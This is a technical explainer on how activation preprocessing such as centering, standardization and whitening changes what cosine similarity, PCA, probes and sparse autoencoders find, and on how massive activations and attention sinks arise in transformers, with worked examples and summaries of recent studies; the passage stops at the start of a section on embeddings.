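# How activation centering and outlier dimensions change what interpretability methods find

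## Activations, and four ways to preprocess them

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer produces a vector of numbers for every piece of that input. The pieces are tokens (words or parts of words) in a language model and patches of an image in a vision model. Each of these vectors is called an activation. It has d coordinates, where d is 768 in the smallest version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 and 4,096 in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Interpretability researchers study activations to find out what a network represents and how it uses those representations. They measure which activations resemble each other, look for the directions along which activations vary most, train simple classifiers on them, and split them into parts that a person might be able to name. Before doing any of this, they usually preprocess the activations by subtracting an average, rescaling,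 or leaving out certain tokens.

The choice of which tokens to keep can determine the result. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) took 9,811 activations from the middle of GPT-2 and found that 96.7% of their variance lay along the single direction of greatest variance. When they left out the first token of each text, which removed at most 128 activations (1.3%), and recomputed the direction, the share fell to 3.9%. At an early layer of Qwen3-8B, a newer model from Alibaba, it fell from 99.7% to 2.9% once they removed the 0.8% of tokens with exceptionally long activations. Both computations are correct, but GPT-2's activations will appear to lie close to a line if a researcher keeps every token, and to spread over many directions if the researcher drops the first ones.

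### What the methods compute

Most of this work uses activations from the residual stream of a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer keeps one running vector per token. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back, so the vector at any depth is the sum of everything earlier layers have added. A large value that an early layer adds to one coordinate therefore stays there until a later layer cancels it.

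The layers themselves do not read the raw vector. Most modern transformers normalize it on the way into each computation, commonly with a formula called RMSNorm:

RMSNorm(x) = √d · (x / ‖x‖) ⊙ g

Here ‖x‖ is the length of x, g is a fixed gain for each coordinate, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, point out that, apart from the gain, a layer receives only the direction of x, while a researcher who reads the residual stream gets its length as well.

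The mean μ of a large sample of activations is their average, taken coordinate by coordinate. The covariance matrix Σ = E[(x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ], where E is the average over tokens, measures how much each coordinate varies around μ and which coordinates vary together. Its diagonal entries are the variances σᵢ² of the individual coordinates, and their sum is the total variance.

Cosine similarity compares two activations by the angle between them:

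cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

(Here Σᵢ is a sum over coordinates, not the covariance.) The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) uses the version on the right to measure how much each coordinate contributes. If one coordinate is very large in both vectors, it makes up nearly the whole sum, and the cosine is close to 1 whatever the other coordinates are.

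Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the sample varies most. These are the eigenvectors of Σ, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance along its eigenvector. The first principal component, PC1, is the direction with the largest eigenvalue, λ₁. Its share of the variance, λ₁ divided by the total, is the figure that fell sharply in GPT-2.

A linear probe is trained on labeled activations, such as those from sentences that people have marked as positive or negative. Training finds a weight vector w and a constant a such that w·x + a predicts the label of an activation x. If the probe predicts well on new sentences, the property is linearly readable from the activation, and w is a candidate for the direction that encodes it.

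A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, works without labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. In the design that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, brought to language models, the computation has two steps:

z = TopK(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder matrix W has one row per feature and gives each feature a score. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the others to zero. The decoder matrix D has one column per feature, usually of length 1, and these columns are the dictionary. The vectors b and c are learned biases, though some versions omit c. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for GPT-2 have 3,072 features and k = 64, so each activation of 768 numbers becomes a weighted sum of at most 64 directions. Training minimizes the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². An older design uses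 ReLU instead of TopK. ReLU sets only negative scores to zero, so this design adds a penalty α‖z‖₁ on the sum of the feature strengths to keep most of them at zero.

Each score is an inner product, which is the two vectors' lengths multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. A feature can therefore be in the top k because it points in the same direction as the activation or because the activation is long.

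The bias b is a form of centering inside the SAE, because the encoder subtracts it and the decoder adds it back. If b equals μ, the features only need to describe how tokens differ from the average. If b starts at zero, training must move it to μ, and when μ is very large, this happens too slowly to prevent many features from staying dead (inactive on every input).

Researchers usually grade an SAE by the fraction of variance unexplained:

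FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − μ‖²

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the SAE does no better than always returning the mean. Gao and colleagues report the same quantity as normalized mean squared error, and many papers report 1 − FVU as variance explained. The denominator of FVU is the total variance, so when one direction accounts for almost all of the variance, an SAE can score well by reconstructing that direction accurately.

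### The four operations

Centering subtracts the mean:

x ↦ x − μ

Centering preserves the difference between any two activations, since (x − μ) − (y − μ) = x − y. It therefore also preserves distances and the covariance Σ. It removes only the activations' overall location relative to the origin. Cosine similarity depends on that location because it measures angles from the origin, so centering can change every cosine in a sample without changing the distance between any two points.

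Standardization also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation:

xᵢ ↦ (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

After standardization, every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1. This preserves the correlations between coordinates but removes differences in scale, so no coordinate can dominate a similarity merely because its values are large. However, a coordinate that hardly varies, and that the network may hardly use, now counts as much as any other. The result also depends on the choice of axes, so rotating the space before standardizing changes it.

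Unit-length scaling divides each activation by its own length:

x ↦ x / ‖x‖

Scaling each activation to the same length needs no statistics from other tokens. It discards the activation's length but keeps its direction, so cosines between activations don't change. The best argument for it is that RMSNorm does something similar before a layer receives the vector. A researcher can store the original length if it is needed later, for example to put an SAE's output back into the model. In their preprocessing experiments, Delisle and Tan scale activations after centering them. Scaling before centering is a different operation and can give the opposite answer.

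Whitening removes correlations as well as differences of scale. Sarawatula and Klindt (2026), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, set out the steps. They estimate μ and Σ from a sample of activations and factor the covariance as Σ = VΛVᵀ, where the columns of V are the principal components and Λ is a diagonal matrix of eigenvalues. Then they apply

x ↦ Λ^(−1/2) Vᵀ (x − μ)

The factor Vᵀ rotates the centered activation onto the principal components, and Λ^(−1/2) divides each component by its standard deviation. The result has identity covariance, so every direction has variance 1 and PCA can't rank them. The inverse map, VΛ^(1/2), restores the original scale after an SAE has processed the whitened activations.

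Whitening greatly magnifies directions with almost no variance, some of which may hold only noise. The usual safeguard is to divide by √(λᵢ + ε) instead of √λᵢ. Delisle and Tan set ε to one ten-thousandth of the largest eigenvalue, so the largest eigenvalue affects how much whitening magnifies every small direction.

Papers also use "subtract the mean" for an operation different from centering. Gao and colleagues average the d coordinates within a single activation, subtract that average from each coordinate, and scale the result to unit length. *ScopeSAE* (2026), which describes an SAE for activations from many layers at once, similarly subtracts each token's own coordinate average and divides by the token's own standard deviation. These operations treat each token separately and don't use μ. Gao and colleagues instead remove an offset common to all tokens by starting the bias b at the geometric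 median of a sample of activations (the point whose summed distance to all of them is smallest).

Preprocessing can also be hard to detect when using a trained SAE. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) fold the mean and standard deviation of their activations into the SAE's weights after training. The finished SAE takes raw activations, so users can't tell from how they call it that it was trained on normalized ones.

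### Five tokens

A small example shows when centering works. The four activations (100, 1, 0), (100, −1, 0), (100, 0, 1) and (100, 0, −1) differ only in their second and third coordinates, where the first two activations are exact opposites. Yet the cosine similarity of those two is 9,999/10,001, or 0.9998, barely below the 0.9999 for (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1).

The mean is (100, 0, 0). Centering subtracts it from each vector, leaving (0, 1, 0), (0, −1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1). The cosine becomes −1 for opposed pairs and 0 for all other pairs. If we instead subtracted each token's own coordinate average, opposed pairs would still have a cosine above 0.999.

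Adding a fifth token, (1100, 0, 0), raises the first coordinate of the mean to (4 × 100 + 1100)/5 = 300. After centering, the four ordinary tokens have −200 in that coordinate, so (100, 1, 0) becomes (−200, 1, 0). The cosine of the opposed pair is 0.99995, slightly higher than with no preprocessing. The one unusual token has moved the mean far from every token, so the centered vectors of the ordinary tokens all point in nearly the same direction.

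Three other treatments of the same five tokens do better.

| Treatment | (100, 1, 0) becomes | Cosine with (100, −1, 0) | Cosine with (100, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (100, 1, 0) | 0.9998 | 0.9999 |
| Centering | (−200, 1, 0) | 0.99995 | 0.99998 |
| Subtracting the median of each coordinate | (0, 1, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| Standardization | (−0.5, 1.58, 0) | −0.82 | 0.09 |
| Unit-length scaling, then centering | (−0.00001, 0.01, 0) | −1.00 | 0.00 |

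The median works because the fifth token counts as only one point, however large it is. The geometric median, at about (100.26, 0, 0), works nearly as well and gives the opposed pair a cosine of −0.875. But subtracting a median leaves the fifth token, now at (1000, 0, 0), where it was relative to the others. Σ doesn't change, so any method that depends on variance still has the problem.

Standardization leaves the ordinary tokens off center but shrinks the coordinate that has the spikes. Its variance is 160,000, so dividing by the standard deviation of 400 turns −200 into −0.5. How well this works depends on how rare the spikes are. Suppose a fraction p of all tokens has a spike of height h in a coordinate that is otherwise constant. Centering leaves the ordinary tokens at −ph. The standard deviation is h√(p(1 − p)), so standardization puts them at −√(p/(1 − p)), whatever the height h. This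 is −0.5 with one spike in five tokens and about −0.1 with one in a hundred. In the second case, if the spikes were 1,000 high, centering alone would still leave the ordinary tokens at −10, and the opposed pair would have a cosine of 0.98. Standardization also shrinks any other information in the coordinate. If the ordinary tokens differed there by 1 or 2 in some meaningful way, dividing by 400 would nearly erase the difference.

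The coordinates in this example are uncorrelated, so whitening with a negligible ε gives the opposed pair the same cosine as standardization, −0.82. The largest eigenvalue is 160,000, so Delisle and Tan's setting makes ε equal to 16, which is forty times the variance of the second coordinate. An ε this large shrinks the informative coordinates, and the cosine becomes +0.61.

Unit-length scaling works here because the fifth token, though eleven times as long as the others, points in almost the same direction, so scaling puts it right next to them. If the spike were in another coordinate, as in (100, 1000, 0), the token would still point in a different direction after scaling. It would pull the mean toward it, and the opposed pair would end with a cosine of 0.999. Scaling also has to come before centering, because scaling afterward changes no cosine and would leave the pair in the original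 example at 0.99995.

In PCA on the five tokens, PC1 is the first coordinate and accounts for 99.9995% of the variance. Without the fifth token, that coordinate has no variance, and the second and third each account for half of the total. This is a small version of the GPT-2 result. FVU can be just as misleading. An SAE that returns the first coordinate exactly and zero for the other two loses everything that separates the ordinary tokens, yet its average squared error is 0.8 against a total variance of 160,000.8, which gives an FVU of 0.000005. On the four ordinary tokens alone, the same reconstruction has an FVU of 1.

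### Constant offsets and rare spikes

The four-token sample has a constant offset, meaning one coordinate is large on every token and hardly varies. The fifth token adds a rare spike. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) make the same distinction in real networks, separating outliers that belong to a coordinate and persist across all inputs from outliers that belong to individual tokens. Constant offsets are prominent in the protein models ESM3 and AlphaFold3, where a few coordinates are far larger than the others on every input. Spikes often accompany attention sinks, which are tokens that receive much of the attention although they carry little information, such as the opening tokens of GPT-2's texts.

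Simon and colleagues also found outliers like the fifth token in real models. They compared the mean with the geometric median in 19 models of language, images, proteins and genomes. The two agreed closely in 15 models. In the other four, two DINOv3 vision models and two ModernBERT language models, a small fraction of very long activations made the mean 1.7 to 5.5 times as long as the median. In three of those four, the mean also pointed well away from the typical token, with a cosine similarity to the median between 0.29 and 0.72. The geometric median is robust to such outliers as long as they make up fewer than half of the activations, and Simon and colleagues adopted it as their default center.

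A single coordinate can have both a large mean and a large variance. In the last layer of XLNet, a language model from 2019, Timkey and van Schijndel found a coordinate with a mean of 180, while the others averaged −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Centering removes this mean, but not the coordinate's large variation from token to token. Subtracting the mean made cosine similarities match human judgments of word similarity substantially better in most models, but not in the final layers of XLNet and GPT-2, where one to three coordinates still drove the differences between cosine similarities.

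Rare spikes can dominate the covariance Σ even when the mean and median agree. GPT-2 is one of the 15 models in which the two centers agree, yet it is also the model whose PC1 share drops from 96.7% to 3.9%. A fraction p of tokens with spikes of height h moves the mean by ph but adds about ph² to the variance. If one token in a hundred has a spike of height 1,000, the mean moves by 10 and the variance grows by 9,900. PCA, whitening and FVU all depend on Σ, so agreement between the mean and median isn't enough to show that a set of activations is safe to use with them.

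## How outlier dimensions and attention sinks arise

Rare spikes like the ones at GPT-2's first tokens occur in most large language models, and researchers found them in several settings before anyone connected the findings. In *BERT Busters* (2021), Kovaleva and colleagues described a few unusually large coordinates in models the size of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, and found that the models worked much worse without them. Puccetti and colleagues then linked those coordinates to how often tokens appear in the training data. In 2022 Dettmers and colleagues encountered outliers while running language models in 8-bit arithmetic to save memory. An 8-bit integer has only 256 possible values, so if the largest must represent a number in the thousands, almost every ordinary value rounds to zero. Their method, LLM.int8(), handled the outlier coordinates separately at higher precision. In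 2023 Xiao and colleagues named attention sinks and showed that a model could keep working on texts longer than its training texts if it kept the sink tokens in memory.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that attention sinks and the most extreme values occur at the same tokens. They call a value massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In Llama 2 7B, the largest values are about 2,600 and 1,500, against a median of 0.2. The massive values in this model always occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first period or newline. In GPT-2 and Llama 2 13B, they occur only at the first token, while in Mistral-7B they also occur at words with little meaning, such as "and" or "of".

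### How a spike forms and becomes a sink

Each transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token on its own. Attention runs in parallel heads. In each head, every token has a query, a key and a value, each a linear function of the token's normalized activation. The head takes the inner product of a token's query with its own key and with the keys of all earlier tokens. The softmax function turns these inner products into positive weights that add up to one, and the head returns the weighted average of the values.

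The spike usually begins in a feed-forward part near the start of the network. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced it in Llama 2 7B to the second of 32 layers. The feed-forward part there computes

F(h) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h)

where h is the normalized activation, the three W's are learned matrices, and SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. At spike tokens SiLU has hardly any effect, so each output coordinate is a sum of products of two linear functions of h. In the coordinates that spike, one direction s dominates this sum, and output coordinate k is approximately

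F(h)ₖ ≈ λₖ (s·h)²

Here λₖ is very large, and s is nearly the same for every spike coordinate. The output grows with the square of a token's component along s. Most tokens have almost no component along s and get ordinary outputs, but a token that lines up with s gets enormous values in all the spike coordinates, in nearly fixed proportions.

First tokens line up with s because they can attend only to themselves. A first token's attention weight on itself is always one, so the attention part applies the same linear map to it in every text, and in trained models this map turns almost any token toward s. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each item of a model's vocabulary in first position, more than 98% of them spiked in all seven models tested. The same items rarely spiked later in a text. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose input vectors had barely moved from their starting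 values. Periods and newlines line up with s for a different reason. Their input vectors point nearly the same way as RMSNorm's gains, which makes their normalized activations large. In many early heads, these tokens then attend mostly to themselves, so they go through nearly the same fixed map as a first token.

The large values stay in the residual stream because the middle layers typically add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller to those coordinates. In Llama 2 7B, the next-to-last layer cancels the large values by adding values of about the same size and opposite sign.

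In between, every layer normalizes the spike token before using it. The two largest values in Llama 2 7B average 2,557 and −1,507, so the whole activation has a length of about 2,970. Ignoring the gains, RMSNorm rescales it to length √4,096 = 64. The two large values become 55 and −32, and a typical coordinate of 0.2 becomes 0.004. The differences between spike tokens almost vanish. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between spike tokens was close to 1 after the second layer, although the tokens had differed before it.

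A key is a linear function of this nearly constant vector, so within a head all spike tokens have nearly the same key. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens point closer to that key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, so the spike token becomes a sink. The difference in score can be small. In Llama 2 7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues found that many scores for ordinary tokens were negative and those for spike tokens were slightly positive, which was enough for softmax to give the spike tokens most of the weight. Sink tokens also tend to have unusually short value vectors, so a head that attends to one adds little to the residual stream.

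Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that the first token's activation grows abruptly at one layer in models of different sizes and families. In Qwen3-4B it is layer 7. RMSNorm's largest gains in that layer fall on coordinates where the first token's activation is already concentrated, so the feed-forward block receives a larger input for the first token than for any other. The block then amplifies that token's activation until it is hundreds or thousands of times as large as the others. Attention sinks begin in the next layer. Qwen3-4B doesn't add a special start token to its texts, so its spikes can't come from a fixed input vector.

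Standard feed-forward layers make spikes appear suddenly, but spikes can form without them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models that replaced these layers with either a single linear map or extra attention. In these models, spikes grew gradually over many layers and reached 688 and 637, compared with 3,818 in the standard design.

### Setting the values to zero or to their mean

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested whether the model uses these values by overwriting them once, at the layer where they first appear, and letting the rest of the computation run as usual. In Llama 2 7B, setting four values to zero raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, from 5.47 to infinity on Wikipedia text. Average accuracy on five benchmark tasks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values did no harm.

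They then replaced each massive value with its average over 100 texts. Perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94%. In the 13B model, zeroing the values raised perplexity from 4.88 to 5,729, while replacing them with their averages left it at 4.88. The model depends on the massive values but makes almost no use of how they vary from text to text. Researchers can therefore leave these values out of a sample of activations and lose very little information about the text, even though zeroing them in the running model severely damages its performance.

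Sun, Chen and colleagues concluded that massive activations act as a bias, a constant that the network adds regardless of its input. According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), they argued that the sink tokens contribute nearly the same vector to every token that attends to them. Their training experiment supports this, because massive activations did not form when they gave the attention layers extra learned keys and values to serve as explicit biases.

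### Size and growth

The largest activation values vary widely between models. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares 27 versions of recent open models on the same 5,000 texts. The peaks ranged from the hundreds in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models to 696,320 in Google's Gemma 3 27B. Of the 24 versions in the main comparison, 20 met the 2024 definition of massive activations. One of the other four, Qwen2.5-1.5B, peaked at 7,968, but this was only about 570 times the median of 13.9 at the same token, which is too low a ratio to meet the definition.

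The number of parameters does not reliably predict the peak. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their feed-forward parameters for each token, had peaks 14 to 23 times lower than ordinary models of similar size. For example, the peak was 1,512 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and 35,328 in Qwen3-32B, an ordinary one. Model families also differ in how the peak changes with depth. In Qwen2.5 it jumps early and stays level, as in Llama 2. In Qwen3.5 and Gemma it grows with depth, so the choice of layer matters more.

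McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, tracked massive activations through training in models of 51 million parameters and in Pythia, a family of research models with public checkpoints. Chance determines which coordinates become outliers. Three training runs of Pythia-410M that differed only in their random seed shared none of their top three coordinates. In the run that McClendon and colleagues tracked, the eventual top three were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000. A list of outlier coordinates from one model is therefore no use for another, even if the two share a design and training data.

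Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, limits the growth. McClendon and colleagues restarted training near the peak and found that the typical size of the sink token's coordinates kept rising without weight decay but fell by 11% with it, even at a constant learning rate. The peak of the largest value varied roughly as the inverse square root of the decay coefficient, so four times as much decay would roughly halve it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also found that weight decay limits the largest value, which reached 12,275 in their 7B model without decay and 3,818 with it. Results on longer training are less consistent. In the same 7B design, the largest value dropped to 1,848 when Sun, Canziani and colleagues doubled the training data to 200 billion tokens, but Chen, Tian and colleagues saw it rise from 7,648 to 10,240 in Ling-mini as training went from 5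 to 20 trillion tokens.

### Hybrid models

Some recent models use ordinary softmax attention in only a few layers and linear attention in the rest. Linear attention compresses earlier tokens into a fixed-size summary, which takes less compute on long texts. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, found that spikes in these hybrids rise just before each softmax layer. In ten models with one softmax layer in every twelve, the peak came in the layer directly before softmax attention in at least 99.4% of cases. When they followed a single coordinate in one model, they found that layer 11 added the spike to a token, and layer 12 used that token as a sink and then canceled most of the spike.

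The spikes last longer when softmax layers are closer together. In a hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters, the average level between two spikes rose from 18.4% of the lower spike to 77.8% when the share of softmax layers rose from one in twelve to one in three. Ordinary transformers look like the end of this progression, since their values stay high through most of the network. The timing of the spikes is good evidence that they have a function in softmax attention. It also means that two neighboring layers in a hybrid can have very different cosines or principal components only because one comes just before softmax attention.

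Su and colleagues also found that deleting the spikes reduces accuracy. They zeroed the first token's four largest values at the input of every softmax layer in six models, and average accuracy fell by between 22% and 64% relative to its original level. The loss was 88% on one test of finding a fact in a long text, but only 5% on a test of physical common sense. Zeroing four random coordinates made almost no difference in the two models where they tried it. In those two models, they also replaced each spike with the mean of its coordinate, and retrieval again got worse. This is consistent with the Llama result, because the replacement removed the spike, whereas the averages in the Llama experiment were themselves in the hundreds or thousands.

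### Competing explanations

Sinks and spikes usually occur together, so it is hard to tell from finished models which causes the other. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7B models on 100 billion tokens, changing one setting at a time, and measured sinks and spikes separately. A "head with a sink" puts a large share of its attention on the first token.

| Change from the standard design | Heads with a sink | Largest value | Perplexity |
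|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Gate on each attention output that depends on the current token | 4.5% | 202 | 10.0 |
| Gate on each attention output with fixed settings | 42.2% | 1,922 | 10.1 |
| Extra RMSNorm on the output of each part | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| DynamicTanh in place of RMSNorm | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| Training loss from positions 1,024 to 4,096 only | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |
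| No weight decay | 33.8% | 12,275 | 10.4 |

The oldest explanation of sinks is that softmax forces a head's attention weights to add up to one. When no token is relevant, the head must still put its attention somewhere, and a token with a short value vector adds little to the head's output. Comparing the two gates in the table tests this idea well, because a gate multiplies the head's output by learned numbers and so can shut it off without a sink. Sinks nearly disappeared when the gate could respond to the current token, but not when its settings were fixed. So sinks seem to let a head turn off its output for some tokens and not others. This is most useful for heads that attend only to nearby text, which may be why sinks also became rare when the model trained only on predictions with a long context.

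The softmax constraint doesn't explain why the values are so large, because the table includes models with many sinks and only small spikes. Sun, Canziani and colleagues attribute the size to pre-normalization, the now standard practice of normalizing the input to each attention or feed-forward part but not its output, so nothing limits how much a part can add to the residual stream. Adding an RMSNorm to the output imposes a limit, and this reduced the largest value from 3,818 to 520 while the sinks remained. DynamicTanh, which squashes each coordinate separately, reduced it even further. Without RMSNorm, a huge coordinate can no longer shrink all the others to produce the nearly constant vector that sinks usually rely on, but sinks still formed through another mechanism.

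Pre-normalization allows large values, but it gives training no obvious reason to produce them. Each part of the network receives only the normalized activation, so going from 1,000 to 10,000 changes its input very little. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, looked for the reason in the backward pass, where training computes gradients (how the error would change with each number in the network). For the value vector of token s in one head, the gradient is

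Σₜ aₜₛ uₜ

where aₜₛ is the attention weight that token t gives to s, and uₜ is the gradient at the head's output for t. If hundreds of tokens attend to the first one, their gradients all add up there. In the models Chen, Lin and Yao examined, the first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens. RMSNorm reduces a gradient passing back through it roughly in proportion to the length of the activation, so a very long activation protects the earlier layers from this concentration.

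They tested the explanation by scaling down the gradients that flow back through short value vectors. In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, the first token's gradient fell from 40 times the average to 5.6 times, and its activation became much shorter, but the sinks remained. A second version changed only the gradients, leaving the forward computation unchanged, and gave the same result. This is the strongest causal evidence so far on why the spikes grow. McClendon and colleagues deleted large coordinates one at a time and found that the gradient depended on the length of the whole activation, and that the largest coordinate mattered no more than other large ones.

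Still, the gradients from sinks can't be the only thing that sets the activation's size. In the long-context row of the table, the largest value increases tenfold while the share of heads with a sink falls by more than two thirds. If sink gradients alone set the size, we would expect the largest value to shrink. This explanation also gives a minimum length for the activation but no maximum, and weight decay helps limit the length.

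None of this explains why the spikes sit in single coordinates. If we rotated the residual stream and adjusted the weights to match, the model would make the same predictions, so nothing in the mathematics favors a coordinate over any other direction. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, ruled out normalization and rounding errors as the source and tentatively attributed the spikes to Adam, the most common training algorithm. Adam scales each parameter's step by that parameter's own past gradients, so its steps depend on the choice of axes. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) shows this for a simple model made of two matrices, and that plain gradient descent and a newer algorithm called Muon don't depend on the axes in this way. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, attribute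 the uneven spread of a language model's token embeddings to the same scaling.

Caples and Neuhaus tested Adam's effect directly by training the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with gradient descent. They measured excess kurtosis, which is 0 for normally distributed values and high when a few are extreme. It rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent. Gradient descent took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. McClendon and colleagues found that Adam's gradient scaling also maintains large coordinates once they exist. The raw gradients on the weights that produce these coordinates were far too small to offset weight decay, but the scaled gradients were large enough.

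The kurtosis result is convincing about individual coordinates, but it doesn't show whether a model trained without Adam would have first-token activations with unusually large norms. Such an activation could be large in a direction that mixes hundreds of coordinates, and its kurtosis would then be close to 0. Cosine similarity and PCA don't depend on the choice of axes, so a spike in a mixed direction would distort them as much as a spike in a single coordinate, but standardizing each coordinate would no longer shrink it.

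These explanations are compatible. Softmax makes a sink useful to attention heads, the sink concentrates gradients on one token, pre-normalization lets that token's activation grow in response, and Adam favors growth along single coordinates. The evidence for these steps comes from experiments in which changing one component made the effect disappear, but the long-context result suggests that the explanation of the middle steps is incomplete.

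### What removes sinks, spikes or both

Gates that depend on the current token are the best-tested remedy for sinks. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports no sinks in gated models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. Gating also reduces spikes. Consistent with the gradient explanation, *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) attributes this to the gate weakening the gradient that each later token sends back to the first token's value, even if the attention weights stay the same. The largest value fell from 3,818 to 202 in the 7B models above, but only from 6,000 to 2,800 in 2B models that Qiu, Huang and colleagues trained on 120 billion tokens for *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026). In hybrid models, Su and colleagues found weaker spikes in the same places.

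Replacing RMSNorm with DynamicTanh removes spikes and leaves sinks, but studies disagree on whether it hurts performance. Sun, Canziani and colleagues saw no loss in perplexity. Qiu and colleagues could train their model only at a much lower learning rate, and its final loss was 0.259 higher, a large gap compared with the 0.007 between their gated and ungated models. When they added gates to both the attention and DynamicTanh, the gap to a comparable gated model with RMSNorm shrank to 0.018. Whether DynamicTanh can remove spikes without hurting performance seems to depend on the rest of the design. Simply capping large values works less well, and training the ungated model with a cap of 100 failed.

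Explicit biases give the network another place to store constants. OpenAI's GPT-OSS has learned sinks built into its attention, and Qiu and colleagues report that its real tokens have neither attention sinks nor massive activations. But Chen, Tian and colleagues measured an activation of 43,008 in gpt-oss-20b, more than 7,000 times the median at the same token. Qiu and colleagues averaged over all layers, while Chen, Tian and colleagues searched every layer for the maximum, so the latter's larger survey is the better guide to whether extreme values occur.

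Vision transformers also have massive activations, in fixed coordinates but at patches that differ from image to image. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that registers, which are extra tokens added alongside the patches, take on values that don't depend on the image. This suggests that registers give these constants a dedicated place but don't remove the need for them. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that a separate, protected channel for the output also failed to eliminate massive activations in language models of 160 and 290 million parameters. A massive activation formed again inside that channel, at the first token and in a fixed coordinate, and pressure to keep the channel sparse made it larger.

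Changing the optimizer has prevented the usual outliers at a larger scale than the 12-million-parameter test. McClendon and colleagues cite a 1.4-billion-parameter model without them, which Park and colleagues trained on a trillion tokens with an optimizer chosen to avoid favoring any axes. Switching optimizers only for fine-tuning has much less effect. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) found somewhat lower kurtosis after fine-tuning with Muon than with Adam on four benchmarks, and slightly higher kurtosis on another.

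Most of these remedies require training a new model, so they don't help a researcher who wants to study an existing one. But preprocessing that is essential for other models can be pointless for a model trained with one of these remedies.

### Coordinates that are large on every token

Gates and linear attention do not remove another kind of outlier, coordinates that are large on nearly every token. Qiu and colleagues call these "residual sinks". Qwen3-Next, which has gated attention, has no massive activations, and the values in its residual stream never exceed 38.5, but coordinate 1572 is consistently larger than all the others.

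The same coordinate can be an outlier dimension and have massive activations. In Qwen3-235B, coordinate 1423 is large on most tokens and exceeds 1,000 on the first one. In Llama 2, Sun, Chen and colleagues counted 10 outlier coordinates in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model, but none of them had massive activations. They used the definition from the int8 work, which requires a coordinate to exceed 6 at many layers and tokens.

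Qiu and colleagues argue that residual sinks work by increasing RMSNorm's denominator. Suppose a d-dimensional activation has one large coordinate B, and the others together have length r. RMSNorm multiplies every coordinate by √d/√(r² + B²), so a larger B makes the others smaller. With r = 30 and B = 40, the others are 60% as large as they would be if B were zero. The large coordinate itself barely reaches the next computation because its gain is tiny (0.006 in one case, where the average is about 1). The model can therefore scale down a layer's whole input. When Qiu and colleagues added a gate after RMSNorm to do this directly, the largest value in their gated model fell from 2,800 to 430, and the loss improved slightly.

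Large coordinates on every token also occur outside language models. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) cites work that found them at all image positions in diffusion transformers, which generate pictures. The protein models ESM3 and AlphaFold3 have constant offsets of the same kind. Simon and colleagues note that other researchers had seen this pattern in ESMFold, another protein model, and that nobody yet knows why the offsets are much stronger in some architectures and fields than in others.

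Protein models can also have tokens with unusually large activations. *Towards Understanding the Shape of Representations in Protein Language Models* (2025) corrects the first version of its analysis, which had included the start token in ESM2 and the end token in Ankh. Both tokens have activations with much larger norms than the rest. Removing them raised the estimated number of dimensions that the proteins' representations occupy at every depth, but the estimate still rose and fell across the layers in the same pattern.

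## Cosine similarity between embeddings, before and after centering

Constant offsets and rare spikes both distort cosine similarity, and researchers saw the distortion years before they could explain it. Much of this work studies embeddings, which are vectors that represent words or tokens. Word2Vec and GloVe, two methods from the 2010s, give each word one fixed embedding. A language model likewise stores one embedding for each vocabulary item. Many papers also use "contextual embedding" to mean an activation, which changes with the surrounding text.

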